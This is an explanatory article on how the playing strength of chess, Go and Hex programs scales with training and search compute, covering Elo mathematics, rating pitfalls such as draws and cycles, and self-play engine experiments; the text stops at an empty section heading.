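# How skill in game-playing AI grows with computing power, and whether the growth levels off

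## Skill ratings and computing power in game-playing programs

Computer programs have played board games since the 1950s, and their skill is unusually easy to measure. Two programs can play each other hundreds of times, and researchers can convert the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess organisations use for human players. Researchers can also count the computation ("compute") that a program uses, so they can measure how many rating points it gains from ten times as much compute, and whether the next tenfold increase adds as many. In chess, Go and several other games, the gain from each tenfold increase has stayed roughly constant over wide ranges of compute, a pattern known as a log-linear curve. This pattern cannot continue forever in a game that has a best possible way to play, and some curves start to flatten long before programs play perfectly.

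Game-playing programs can use compute to learn before any rated game begins, which is called training compute. They can also use it to look ahead during a game, which is called search compute or test-time compute. Early programs relied almost entirely on search. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated over one hundred million positions per second during play. Most of the strongest later programs use both training and search.

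### Looking ahead

A program choosing a move can consider each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on. These continuations form a tree with the current position at its root. Programmers measure the depth of a search in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. If every position offers *w* moves, a search of *d* plies ends in *w^d* positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) puts *w* at around 35 in the middle of a chess game and around 200 in Go. Four plies of chess therefore lead to about 1.5 million positions, and a fifth raises that to 53 million. Four plies of Go lead to 1.6 billion. Depth therefore increases only with the logarithm of compute. This is one reason to expect the relation between compute and skill to involve logarithms, although extra plies may not all add the same number of rating points.

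Since the tree is too large to follow to the end of the game, the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a quick estimate of which side stands better. In traditional chess programs, this was a weighted sum of features chosen by experts, mainly the number and value of the pieces. The program then carries the estimates back to the root by the minimax rule, taking the highest value among the available moves at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. The evaluation function scores a position as it stands, so it misses a capture that is about to happen, and searching ahead makes up for this.

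Alpha-beta search finds the same answer as minimax while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program has found a move worth 3, and the first reply it examines to a second move shows that the second move is worth at most 2. The program can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because it is already worse than the first. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the *w^d* positions, so the same computer can look twice as deep. A bad ordering saves nothing. Plaat reports that strong programs come close to the best case. Even then, each extra ply of chess multiplies the work by about six.

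Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006, grows the tree unevenly. It repeats a cycle of four steps, often thousands of times for one move. The program follows promising moves down from the root until it leaves the part of the tree it has stored. It adds a new position there. It estimates the value of that position, in the original version by playing random moves until the game ends. Finally it passes the result back up the path, updating the number of visits and the average result at each position on the way. A common rule for choosing which move to follow takes the one with the highest value of

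wins/visits + *C* × √(ln(visits to the parent position)/visits).

The first term favours moves that have done well so far, the second favours moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant *C* sets the balance between the two terms. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search also treat errors in the evaluation differently. Alpha-beta uses minimax, which picks out extreme values, so one badly wrong estimate can reach the root. Monte Carlo tree search averages its estimates, so their errors partly cancel. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests this as one reason Monte Carlo tree search worked well with a neural network, whose estimates are powerful but sometimes erratic. The paper's program, AlphaZero, defeated Stockfish, the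 leading alpha-beta program, while examining 80 thousand chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The number of positions examined is therefore a poor way to compare programs of different designs, though it works well for comparing copies of the same program.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the model for most of the training experiments on compute and skill. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each move, and the value is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, and then improves through self-play, meaning games against itself:

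1. At every move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, of 800 simulations in the 2017 version. The policy steers the search towards likely moves, and the value takes the place of random playouts.
2. The search produces a share of visits for each move, written **π**. These shares are usually a better guide than the policy the search began with. In an example from Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the network at first prefers a move that wins a pawn, the search discovers a dangerous reply, and the visits shift to a safer move. The program draws its move at random according to **π** and plays on.
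3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy **p** moves closer to **π** and the value *v* moves closer to *z*. Formally it reduces the quantity (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖², whose last term discourages large weights θ. The improved network then plays the next games.

The loop uses no human games. It works because the network learns to choose, without searching, moves that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from these better first guesses and can find even better moves.

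In 2017 a full chess training run took nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. In 2026 Braun ran the same kind of training loop on eight consumer graphics cards. It took two and a half days and 3.25 million games, and renting the machine cost about $43.

Most of the computation in training goes into playing the games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, therefore define training compute as the product of four numbers: the training steps, the new positions needed for each step, the simulations per move, and the arithmetic in one evaluation by the network. They leave out the weight updates because their networks made roughly 2,000 evaluations for every update pass. Training compute defined this way consists almost entirely of searches, but the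 term "search compute" covers only the look-ahead in the games that a finished program plays.

A trained network can play with no search, a short search or a very long one, so its rating depends on the compute used in both training and play. A graph of rating against one kind of compute has to hold the other fixed or show how it varied. To some extent, each can replace the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found this surprising at first, since search during play seemed to need so much less compute than training. Jones's explanation was that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across every position that might come up.

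### From results to ratings

The Elo system gives each player a number such that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 100 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 400-point lead raises the expected score to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. These percentages are shares of the available points and may include many draws. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It therefore scored 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo.

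The same prediction has a simpler form, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Each player has a positive number called its playing strength, and

expected score = own strength/(own strength + opponent's strength).

As Neumann and Gros explain, the Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent therefore has ten times the opponent's strength and an expected score of 10/11. A 100-point lead means about 1.8 times the strength.

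Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so each study has to choose its own zero. Jones set perfect play to zero, which gives weaker players negative ratings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which extends Elo to single-player tasks by simulating matches between programs, sets random play to zero. A rating of 3,000 in one study may therefore not be comparable to a rating of 3,000 in another, though gains within a study are easier to compare.

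### Reading a graph of rating against compute

Graphs in this field usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a graph has the equation

rating = *a* + *d* × log₁₀(compute),

where *d* is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase. Some authors give the gain per doubling instead, and a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. Because Elo is itself a logarithm, a straight line also means that playing strength grows as a power of compute.

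A straight line on this graph still means that each additional unit of compute adds fewer rating points than the one before. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 extra units, while going from 100,000 to a million takes 900,000 for the same number of points. On an ordinary axis, the curve would rise steeply and then look almost flat. "Diminishing returns" can therefore describe either a log-linear curve or one where even the gain per tenfold increase in compute is shrinking. The second meaning is the relevant one when asking whether the growth levels off.

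Braun's chess program improved with each tenfold increase in search, but by less each time. The trained network rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points.

### Why a curve bends

When a skill curve flattens, researchers call it saturation. The game, the method or the measurement can cause it, and the shape of the curve alone does not show which.

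A game limits how strong a program can become, because no program can improve on perfect play, meaning play that never worsens the result obtainable from a position. Showing that a program has reached this limit requires independent knowledge of perfect play. Neumann and Gros could check this for Connect Four, in which players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four, because a solver can compute the best moves. Their programs' ratings rose in a straight line and then flattened. In matches against the solver, the largest networks came within ten rating points of it, so more compute could add almost nothing.

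A method can stop improving while much stronger play is still possible, for instance because the network is too small or the training games are too much alike. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, every training run climbed from random play to a plateau, and many of the plateaus lay well below perfect play. The compute frontier, which is the best rating that any run achieved at each level of compute, kept rising because larger networks surpassed the ratings at which smaller ones stalled. A plateau in a single run is therefore weak evidence about how much better the game can be played. Braun's program also stopped improving much with further training, but it was about 400 points below the strongest Stockfish settings on the same scale, so stronger chess was clearly possible. Braun suggested changes to the training method, such as larger networks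 and deeper searches during self-play.

Measurement problems are harder to spot. Silver and colleagues noted that frequent draws in high-level chess tend to compress the Elo scale compared with shogi or Go. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of a game where this assumption fails completely and ratings carry no information. Even in ordinary chess, a program's rating depends on its opponent. At 100 searches per move, Braun's program rated 2,328 against one setting of Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger one. The 128-point gap is nearly as large as the program's gain from its last tenfold increase in search.

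The choice of scale alone can make growth in skill appear to level off. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that many performance measures with an upper limit are closely related to measures without one. For example, a percentage score against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%, but an Elo rating has no upper limit. Leads of 400, 800 and 1,200 Elo correspond to expected scores of about 91%, 99% and 99.9%, so a graph of the score flattens while a graph of the rating keeps climbing. The last two scores would be hard to distinguish in a 100-game match, so careful studies add stronger opponents as their programs improve.

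More than one of these causes can affect the same curve. Stronger engines exist, so Braun's shrinking gains from search can't be due to a limit on how well chess can be played. It is still unclear how much of the bend is due to the program and how much to the test. In the match behind the top rating, 56 of the 100 games were draws, and the longest searches examined up to sixteen lines at once, which saves time but somewhat reduces quality.

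## Whether the straight line comes from the Elo scale

Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so a log-linear curve can also be written as a power law. Take the equation of the line, rating = *a* + *d* × log₁₀(compute), divide it by 400 and raise 10 to the power of each side. The result is

playing strength = constant × compute^(*d*/400).

The power *d*/400 is the scaling exponent, usually written α. The constant depends on where a study sets the zero of its rating scale, and it cancels when two players on the same line are compared. As Neumann and Gros point out, a player with *k* times its opponent's compute has an expected score of *k*^α/(*k*^α + 1). Saying that Elo rises linearly with log compute is the same as saying that playing strength is proportional to a power of compute, so no match results could support one claim and contradict the other.

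The table converts three hypothetical slopes.

| Elo per tenfold compute | Scaling exponent | Elo per doubling | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Compute needed to make up a 200-point deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.25 | 151 | 70% | 2.5 times |
| 242 | about 0.6 | 73 | 60% | 6.7 times |
| 220 | 0.55 | 66 | 59% | 8.1 times |

The scores after one doubling of compute are fairly similar across the lines, but the compute needed to catch up differs much more, especially for large deficits. Making up 400 points takes about 6 times the compute on the steepest line and 66 times on the shallowest. A rounded win rate is therefore a poor basis for estimating an exponent. Jones fitted a slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute in Hex, which implies that a player with twice the compute wins 70% of the time. Jones summarized this as about two-thirds, which corresponds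 to an exponent of 1, or 400 Elo per tenfold increase.

### A toy model with random numbers

The two-thirds figure also follows from a simple model, which Jones credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. With *m* draws against *n*, the chance is *m*/(*m* + *n*). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the number of draws as the playing strength, so the exponent is exactly 1. The distribution of the numbers doesn't matter as long as ties are impossible.

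Jones suggested that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better pick winning the game, but treated the match with the toy model as a coincidence until other games showed the same behaviour. Fogelson and colleagues describe a related analogy from Toby Ord that works for any exponent. Each player holds lottery tickets equal to its playing strength, and a single draw decides the game. To double its tickets, a player needs about 3.5 times the compute with an exponent of 0.55 and about 1.7 times with an exponent of 1.25.

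These models show that a log-linear curve can arise without any special feature of chess or Hex, but a good fit is weak evidence of what happens inside a program. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces the formula back to Zermelo in 1928 and describes several later derivations from different assumptions.

The toy model also has no ceiling, since a higher number is always possible. Replacing the random numbers with dice rolls adds a ceiling of six. If each player keeps its highest roll and a tie counts as half a point, a player with two dice scores about 66% against a player with one. Twenty dice score 57% against ten, and forty score only 51% against twenty, because by then both players almost always have a six. One player has twice the compute of the other in each case, but the rating gap between them falls towards zero.

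### Felten's exponentiated Elo

Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, called Elo "the natural measure" of chess skill. He observed that chess computers' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and used this in an argument about self-improving machines. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality.

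In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a follow-up post published by Princeton CITP soon after AlphaZero appeared, Felten accepted the mathematics behind this objection. Exponentiating every Elo rating produces a second scale, which Felten named ExpElo. It predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference, and its predictions are identical to Elo's. ExpElo is the same as playing strength, apart from the choice of base for the exponential. On this scale, the straight line over time becomes an exponential curve. Exponentiating anything that grows linearly has the same effect, so the shape alone can't show which scale to prefer.

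Felten preferred Elo because Arpad Elo proposed it long before the debate about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the U.S. Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced at 200 points each. The even spacing is weak support, since the federation defined its classes in Elo points. A better reason is that a given Elo gap predicts the same score between two beginners as between two champions, a property that notes from the University at Buffalo call "additive invariance". On the ExpElo scale, the score predicted by a given gap depends on the players' level.

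A reader, Sami Liedes, argued that players can only be ordered from worse to better, so every numerical scale is arbitrary and its growth rate is evidence of nothing. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that other tasks have natural measures, such as the error rate in image recognition. Another reader doubted that, asking whether a student who scores 75% on a maths test is 50% better at maths than one who scores 50%.

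Liedes's objection goes too far, because match results show how often one player beats another as well as which one is better. A program that scores 80% against its predecessor has a larger advantage than one that scores 55%, whatever numbers the rating list gives them. But the results don't make a step from 1,000 to 1,200 Elo the same "amount of skill" as a step from 3,000 to 3,200. Whether the two steps are equal depends on what someone wants the skill for. As Fogelson and colleagues note, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion at chess. A stronger engine is therefore of almost no use to someone who only wants to beat humans, though it may still help a lot against the best rival engine.

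### What a change of scale can alter

When compute grows exponentially, skill plotted against time looks linear in Elo and exponential in playing strength. If playing strength is instead plotted against compute on ordinary axes, the shape of the curve depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.55, ten times the compute multiplies playing strength by only 3.5, so the curve bends downwards, while with an exponent of 1.25 it bends upwards.

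A change in the slope shows up on either scale. Suppose a program plays a copy of itself with ten times the compute, and that copy plays another with ten times more. If the larger copy scores 80% in both matches, the gain per tenfold increase is constant on either scale. If the scores are 80% and then 60%, the gain has shrunk on both. The shrinking gains from search in Braun's chess program correspond to exponents of about 1.17, 0.47 and 0.34 for three successive tenfold increases, so its playing strength did not follow a single power law either. A third scale could make Braun's curve look straight by stretching the top, but equal gaps on that scale would no longer predict equal scores.

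The Elo scale also does not affect how much more compute a weaker program needs to match a stronger one. A researcher can measure this without a rating system by giving the weaker program more time until it scores 50% against the stronger one, then dividing its final compute by its starting compute.

### When rating gaps do not add up

A direct match between the weakest and strongest programs on a long curve can't measure the Elo gap between them, because the stronger one would win every game and a score of 100% corresponds to no finite gap. Researchers therefore connect the two through programs in between, which requires rating gaps to add. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) states this assumption in terms of odds: if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018)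 proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a full set of win rates only if the odds multiply in this way for every three players.

Suppose three copies of a program have 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The middle copy scores 75% against the smallest, and the largest scores 75% against the middle one. A 75% score corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, so adding the two leads puts the largest copy 382 points above the smallest and predicts a score of 90% between them. If the largest copy scores only 80% when it plays the smallest directly, its lead is 241 points. All three results rank the copies in the same order, but adding the leads overstates the gap by 141 points.

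The slope of the curve now depends on who plays whom. It is 191 Elo per tenfold increase if only neighbours play, 149 if all three pairs play equally often and the best-fitting ratings are used, and 120 if only the two extremes play. The corresponding exponent falls from 0.48 to 0.30, although none of the copies plays any better or worse. Measuring every copy against the smallest would even bend the curve, since the first tenfold increase would add 191 points and the next only 50. (If the stronger of the two extremes had scored 95% in their direct match, adding the gaps between neighbours would have understated the difference.) *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever gaps fail to add, at least two match schedules lead to different long-run ratings for the same players.

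Failures of additivity can also put players in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues describe a group in which player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 easily beats player 3. If player 1 scores 55% against each opponent, for example, and player 2 scores 95% against player 3, then player 2's scores against its two opponents add up to 1.40 points and player 1's add up to 1.10. When every pair plays equally often, fitted Elo ratings reproduce these totals, so they place player 2 about 77 points above player 1. They therefore predict that player 1 will score 39% against player 2, when it actually scores 55%.

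The mix of opponents matters for the same reason. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an opponent that a program beats can inflate the program's rating, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that near-copies can do the same. Training studies often save dozens of similar versions of one network, so their rating pools may be vulnerable to this problem.

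Long chains have produced large disagreements. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated where one version of AlphaZero would fall on a human Go rating list by linking it to players with known ratings. Different chains gave 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174 Elo. The best human on the list had 3,845, so the estimates put the same program anywhere from 32 to 671 points behind.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) statistically tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight collections of results, mostly from human games, including chess with 185,000 players and Go with 426,000. The test rejected the model in all eight. Yet in six of them, including chess and Go, Elo or a close variant predicted results better than more flexible systems that allow for cycles. Large datasets make even small departures from the model detectable, so rejection does not mean that the predictions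 are bad.

Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success to the small number of games per player, which makes a simple model safer. In simulations where players had many games, the flexible systems did better. Studies of compute and skill are closer to these simulations. Jones, for example, had every pair of programs play 1,024 games. Tang and colleagues also cite de Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov (2018) as finding that the Bradley-Terry model is a poor fit for matches between about 200 chess programs.

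### Cycles

Elo fails more obviously when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) found such a cycle in Go among two stripped-down versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and Zen, a commercial program. One version used only the value network and the other only the policy network. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the actual scores with those that Elo ratings predicted:

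| Match | Actual score of the first player | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each player two numbers in addition to its rating, to represent cyclic effects, and this system predicted the right favourite in all three matches. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a similar problem with simulated football teams. Elo ranked one agent first and another fifth, and implied that the top agent would win 62% of their games, but the fifth-ranked agent won or drew about 60% of them.

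Cycles are probably less of a problem at high levels of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the extent of the cycles as its width. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle because moderately skilled players can have many different weaknesses, and narrow again near perfect play. The paper reports this shape in nine games.

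They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. No serious player behaves like this, so the number is weak evidence of how often cycles arise between real programs. The AlphaGo case fits the picture better, because the full version beat both stripped-down versions and all the earlier programs, so it stood outside the cycle.

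The amount of cycling also differs between games. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. They found a fully transitive order among chess players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II was still less transitive than chess among pairs with more than 200 meetings. A single rating is therefore better justified for chess than for StarCraft II. Copies of one program with different amounts of compute may also be less prone to cycles than programs of different designs, because they share a style, but they could still violate additivity.

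### How draws compress rating gaps

Because a draw is worth half a point, draws pull both players' scores towards 50%. Suppose a stronger program wins three games for each one it loses. With no draws, it scores 75% and leads by 191 Elo. If half the games are draws, it scores 62.5% and leads by 89. If nine in ten are draws, it scores 52.5% and leads by 17. If draws become more common as play improves, an Elo curve can therefore flatten even though the ratio of wins to losses stays the same.

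Draws also limit the Elo lead a match can show. When a fraction *D* of games are draws, a player that never loses averages 1 − *D*/2 points per game. AlphaZero's lead of about 100 Elo over Stockfish was the largest possible with 72 draws in 100 games. *The Stockfish ELO problem*, a forum thread (Banks, 2022), quotes a test in which Stockfish 15's lead shrank from 82 to 26 Elo as the programs got more time to think. With the most time, it lost no games, but 91.7% were draws, which caps the lead at about 29 Elo.

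The most extreme case is correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and most of the top players consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top players are draws. At that rate, a player who won every decisive game would be rated only 17 points above the opponents. Glickman examined 149,731 games between players rated exactly 50 points apart and found that the odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating. Ratings at the top had stagnated, and in 2023 the sport's international federation replaced its Elo system with one by Glickman that treats draws as more likely between stronger players.

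Statisticians disagree about how much a draw should count. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that Elo implicitly uses a special case of a model of draws that Davidson published in 1970. In this special case, equal players draw half their games, whatever their level. Davidson's general model allows other draw rates and sets the ratio of two players' strengths equal to their ratio of wins to losses. Draws then have no effect on the estimated gap between the players, and AlphaZero's 28 wins and no losses would put it infinitely far ahead of Stockfish. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects that draws are evidence about that gap. This seems right for AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, which included 72 draws.

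Elo still correctly reflects the points a program scores, and a program that draws 95% of its games gains few points by playing better. But the rating can't show whether its moves are still improving in ways that rarely change the result. A chess curve that flattens as draws become more common is therefore weaker evidence of a limit on skill than a similar flattening in Hex, where every game has a winner.

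## Matches between copies of one program given unequal search

Programmers isolate the effect of search compute by playing a chess engine against a copy of itself that has a lower limit on search depth, time or nodes (the positions a program examines). Both copies have the same evaluation function and opening book, so any difference in score comes from the extra search or from chance. A series of matches, such as 5 plies against 6 and then 6 against 7, shows whether each addition to the search is worth as many Elo points as the one before. The Elo gains in these matches may be larger than those against unrelated opponents.

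### One ply deeper

Ken Thompson pioneered the method in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. According to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), Belle gained an average of 246 Elo per ply at depths of 3 to 8 plies. A second experiment a year later, at 4 to 9 plies, gave 217. In the 1990s, the programs Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk gained between 195 and 232 per ply. None of these experiments showed a clear decline in the benefit of extra search, though almost everyone had expected one. The Turk's scores rose slightly from 6 plies onwards.

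Heinz argued that the matches were too short to show a decline. Belle's matches had 20 games each. If a player scores 80% in 20 games without draws, the 95% range for its true score is about 62% to 98%, which corresponds to a rating lead of anywhere from about 90 Elo to more than 600. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

Heinz then ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. An early report covers 17,150 games, but the published version has 24,000, split evenly among eight matches. Seven matches were between copies searching to neighbouring depths, and one was between copies searching to the same depth. The two sides swapped colours after each opening, so neither benefited from the better starting positions. Haworth's *Self-Play* (2003) lists the full results.

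| Search depths | Elo gain | Wins for the deeper side | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 plies | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 9 against 8 | 134 | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| 10 against 9 | 115 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| 11 against 10 | 92 | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 35% | 53% | 12% |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half, from 169 Elo to 84. The overall decline is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Haworth's confidence in the last step, from 92 to 84, is only about 90%. The deeper side won less often as depth increased, but its loss rate stayed flat, and Haworth could not explain why.

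Researchers have also looked for diminishing returns without playing games. In a "go-deep" experiment, a program searches a set of positions one ply deeper at a time, and the researcher counts how often the extra ply changes its preferred move. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tested Crafty this way in 1997 and found that it still changed its move in 15% to 17% of positions at depths of 9 to 14 plies. Heinz's program, DarkThought, still did so in about 15% of positions at 16 plies. These steady rates are compatible with Fritz's shrinking gains, because replacing one good move with another may not affect the result of a game.

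Guid and Bratko (2007) ran go-deep experiments on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, using Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that diminishing returns depend on how good the position is for the player and on the quality of the program's evaluation function. The phase of the game and the amount of material matter less. A program with a different evaluation function could therefore have a different curve from Fritz 6.

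### Why a ply and a doubling are different units

Later experimenters mostly doubled the search time or the number of nodes instead of adding a ply. If an extra ply multiplies the work by *b*, it equals log₂(*b*) doublings. With a factor of six, which is typical of well-ordered alpha-beta search in chess, a ply is about 2.6 doublings, so Belle's 217 to 246 Elo per ply would be 84 to 95 Elo per doubling. Two early experiments measured the gain per doubling directly. TechMate gained an average of 156 Elo per doubling of time in 1988, and Zugzwang gained 109 per doubling of speed in 1994.

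The factor has since fallen a great deal because modern engines skip most of the tree. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, lists how many nodes each version needs to reach a given depth from the starting position. Going from depth 20 to depth 30 multiplied the nodes by 31 in Stockfish 9 but only by 10 in Stockfish 17. Doubling the nodes therefore added about two plies in the older version and about three in the newer one. A search to a nominal depth of 30 in such a program does not examine every line to 30 plies.

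The factor also shrinks as a search gets deeper, which complicates the Fritz 6 result. Heinz fixed the nominal depth but left the program's pruning and extensions switched on. If the later plies multiplied Fritz's work by less than the earlier ones, the gain per doubling fell by less than the gain per ply. Without node counts, the halving in Heinz's experiment can't be converted into a change in Elo gained per doubling of compute.

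### Doubling the search

In a 2013 forum thread, *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos tested the commercial engine Houdini 3 over 13 successive doublings. In each match, one copy searched twice as many nodes per move as the other. The early matches had about 5,000 games each, and the last four had about 1,000 each.

| Nodes per move | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
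| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 280 | 18% | 9.9 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 237 | 23% | 7.8 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 156 | 38% | 5.2 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 134 | 47% | 5.4 |
| 1.02 million against 512,000 | 115 | 51% | 4.8 |
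| 2.05 million against 1.02 million | 93 | 57% | 4.1 |
| 4.10 million against 2.05 million | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |
| 8.19 million against 4.10 million | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |
| 16.4 million against 8.19 million | 68 | 67% | 3.9 |

Houdini's gains shrank by more than three-quarters from the first row to the last, whereas a log-linear curve would show the same gain in every row. Laskos summarized the gains with the rule of thumb that doubling from *N* nodes adds about 18,100/(ln *N*)² Elo. The rule fits well, giving 313 for the first row and 71 for the last, but Laskos warned against using it far outside the tested range.

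Komodo 9.3, another commercial engine, followed a similar pattern, gaining less from each successive doubling of time. In *Doubling of time control* (2016), fastgm reported gains of 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo over eight doublings, with 3,000 games in each match.

Some tests have given much lower numbers. In 2021 a copy of Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds for the whole game came out only 14 Elo ahead of a copy with 45 seconds, where chess programmers commonly expected about 70. That match had only 100 games, and its margin of error is easy to work out with a formula from Haworth. If a player averages *s* points per game and a fraction *d* of the games are draws, then

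variance of one game's score = *s*(1 − *s*) − *d*/4.

Dividing the variance of a single game's score by the number of games and taking the square root gives the standard error of the match score. The true score has about a 95% chance of lying within two standard errors of the result. A 14-point Elo lead means scoring about 52 out of 100. If the match had no draws, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from −55 to +84 Elo. If 80% of the games were draws, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the range runs from −16 to +45. Both ranges include zero, so the match could not show that the extra time helped. Most games between such strong copies probably end in draws, so the true gain was probably below 70, but the estimate of 14 is very imprecise. Measuring the gain to within 10 Elo would take about 900 games with 80% draws, and about 4,600 without draws.

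*time odds matches* (2021) compared doublings across 11 engines, starting from one second per move. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 83–89% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 76–92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65–76% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 36–44% |

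Fruit 2.1, rated about 1,000 points below Stockfish 14, gained almost as much from the fourth doubling as from the first. The strongest engines gained far less than Fruit from every doubling. Stockfish 14's rise from 15 to 24 is probably noise, because its sixteen-second version played only 1,000 games, spread over four opponents.

These matches also test whether the gaps between neighbours add up to the gap measured directly. In the Houdini thread, Uri Blass guessed that quadrupling the nodes would gain less than two separate doublings, while Laskos expected it to gain slightly more. When the one-second version of Stockfish 14 played the sixteen-second version directly, the gap was 121 Elo, while the four steps between them added up to 112. For Dragon 2.5, the direct gap was 185 Elo and the sum was 154. Both results fit Laskos's view better, but differences of this size could arise by chance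 in matches this short.

In an older Stockfish project test at one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, a copy with eight times as long led by 218 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. It won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. Smaller speedups also add less in longer games. Running 16% faster was worth 32 Elo in ten-second games and 21 in one-minute games.

### Why draws shrink the gains

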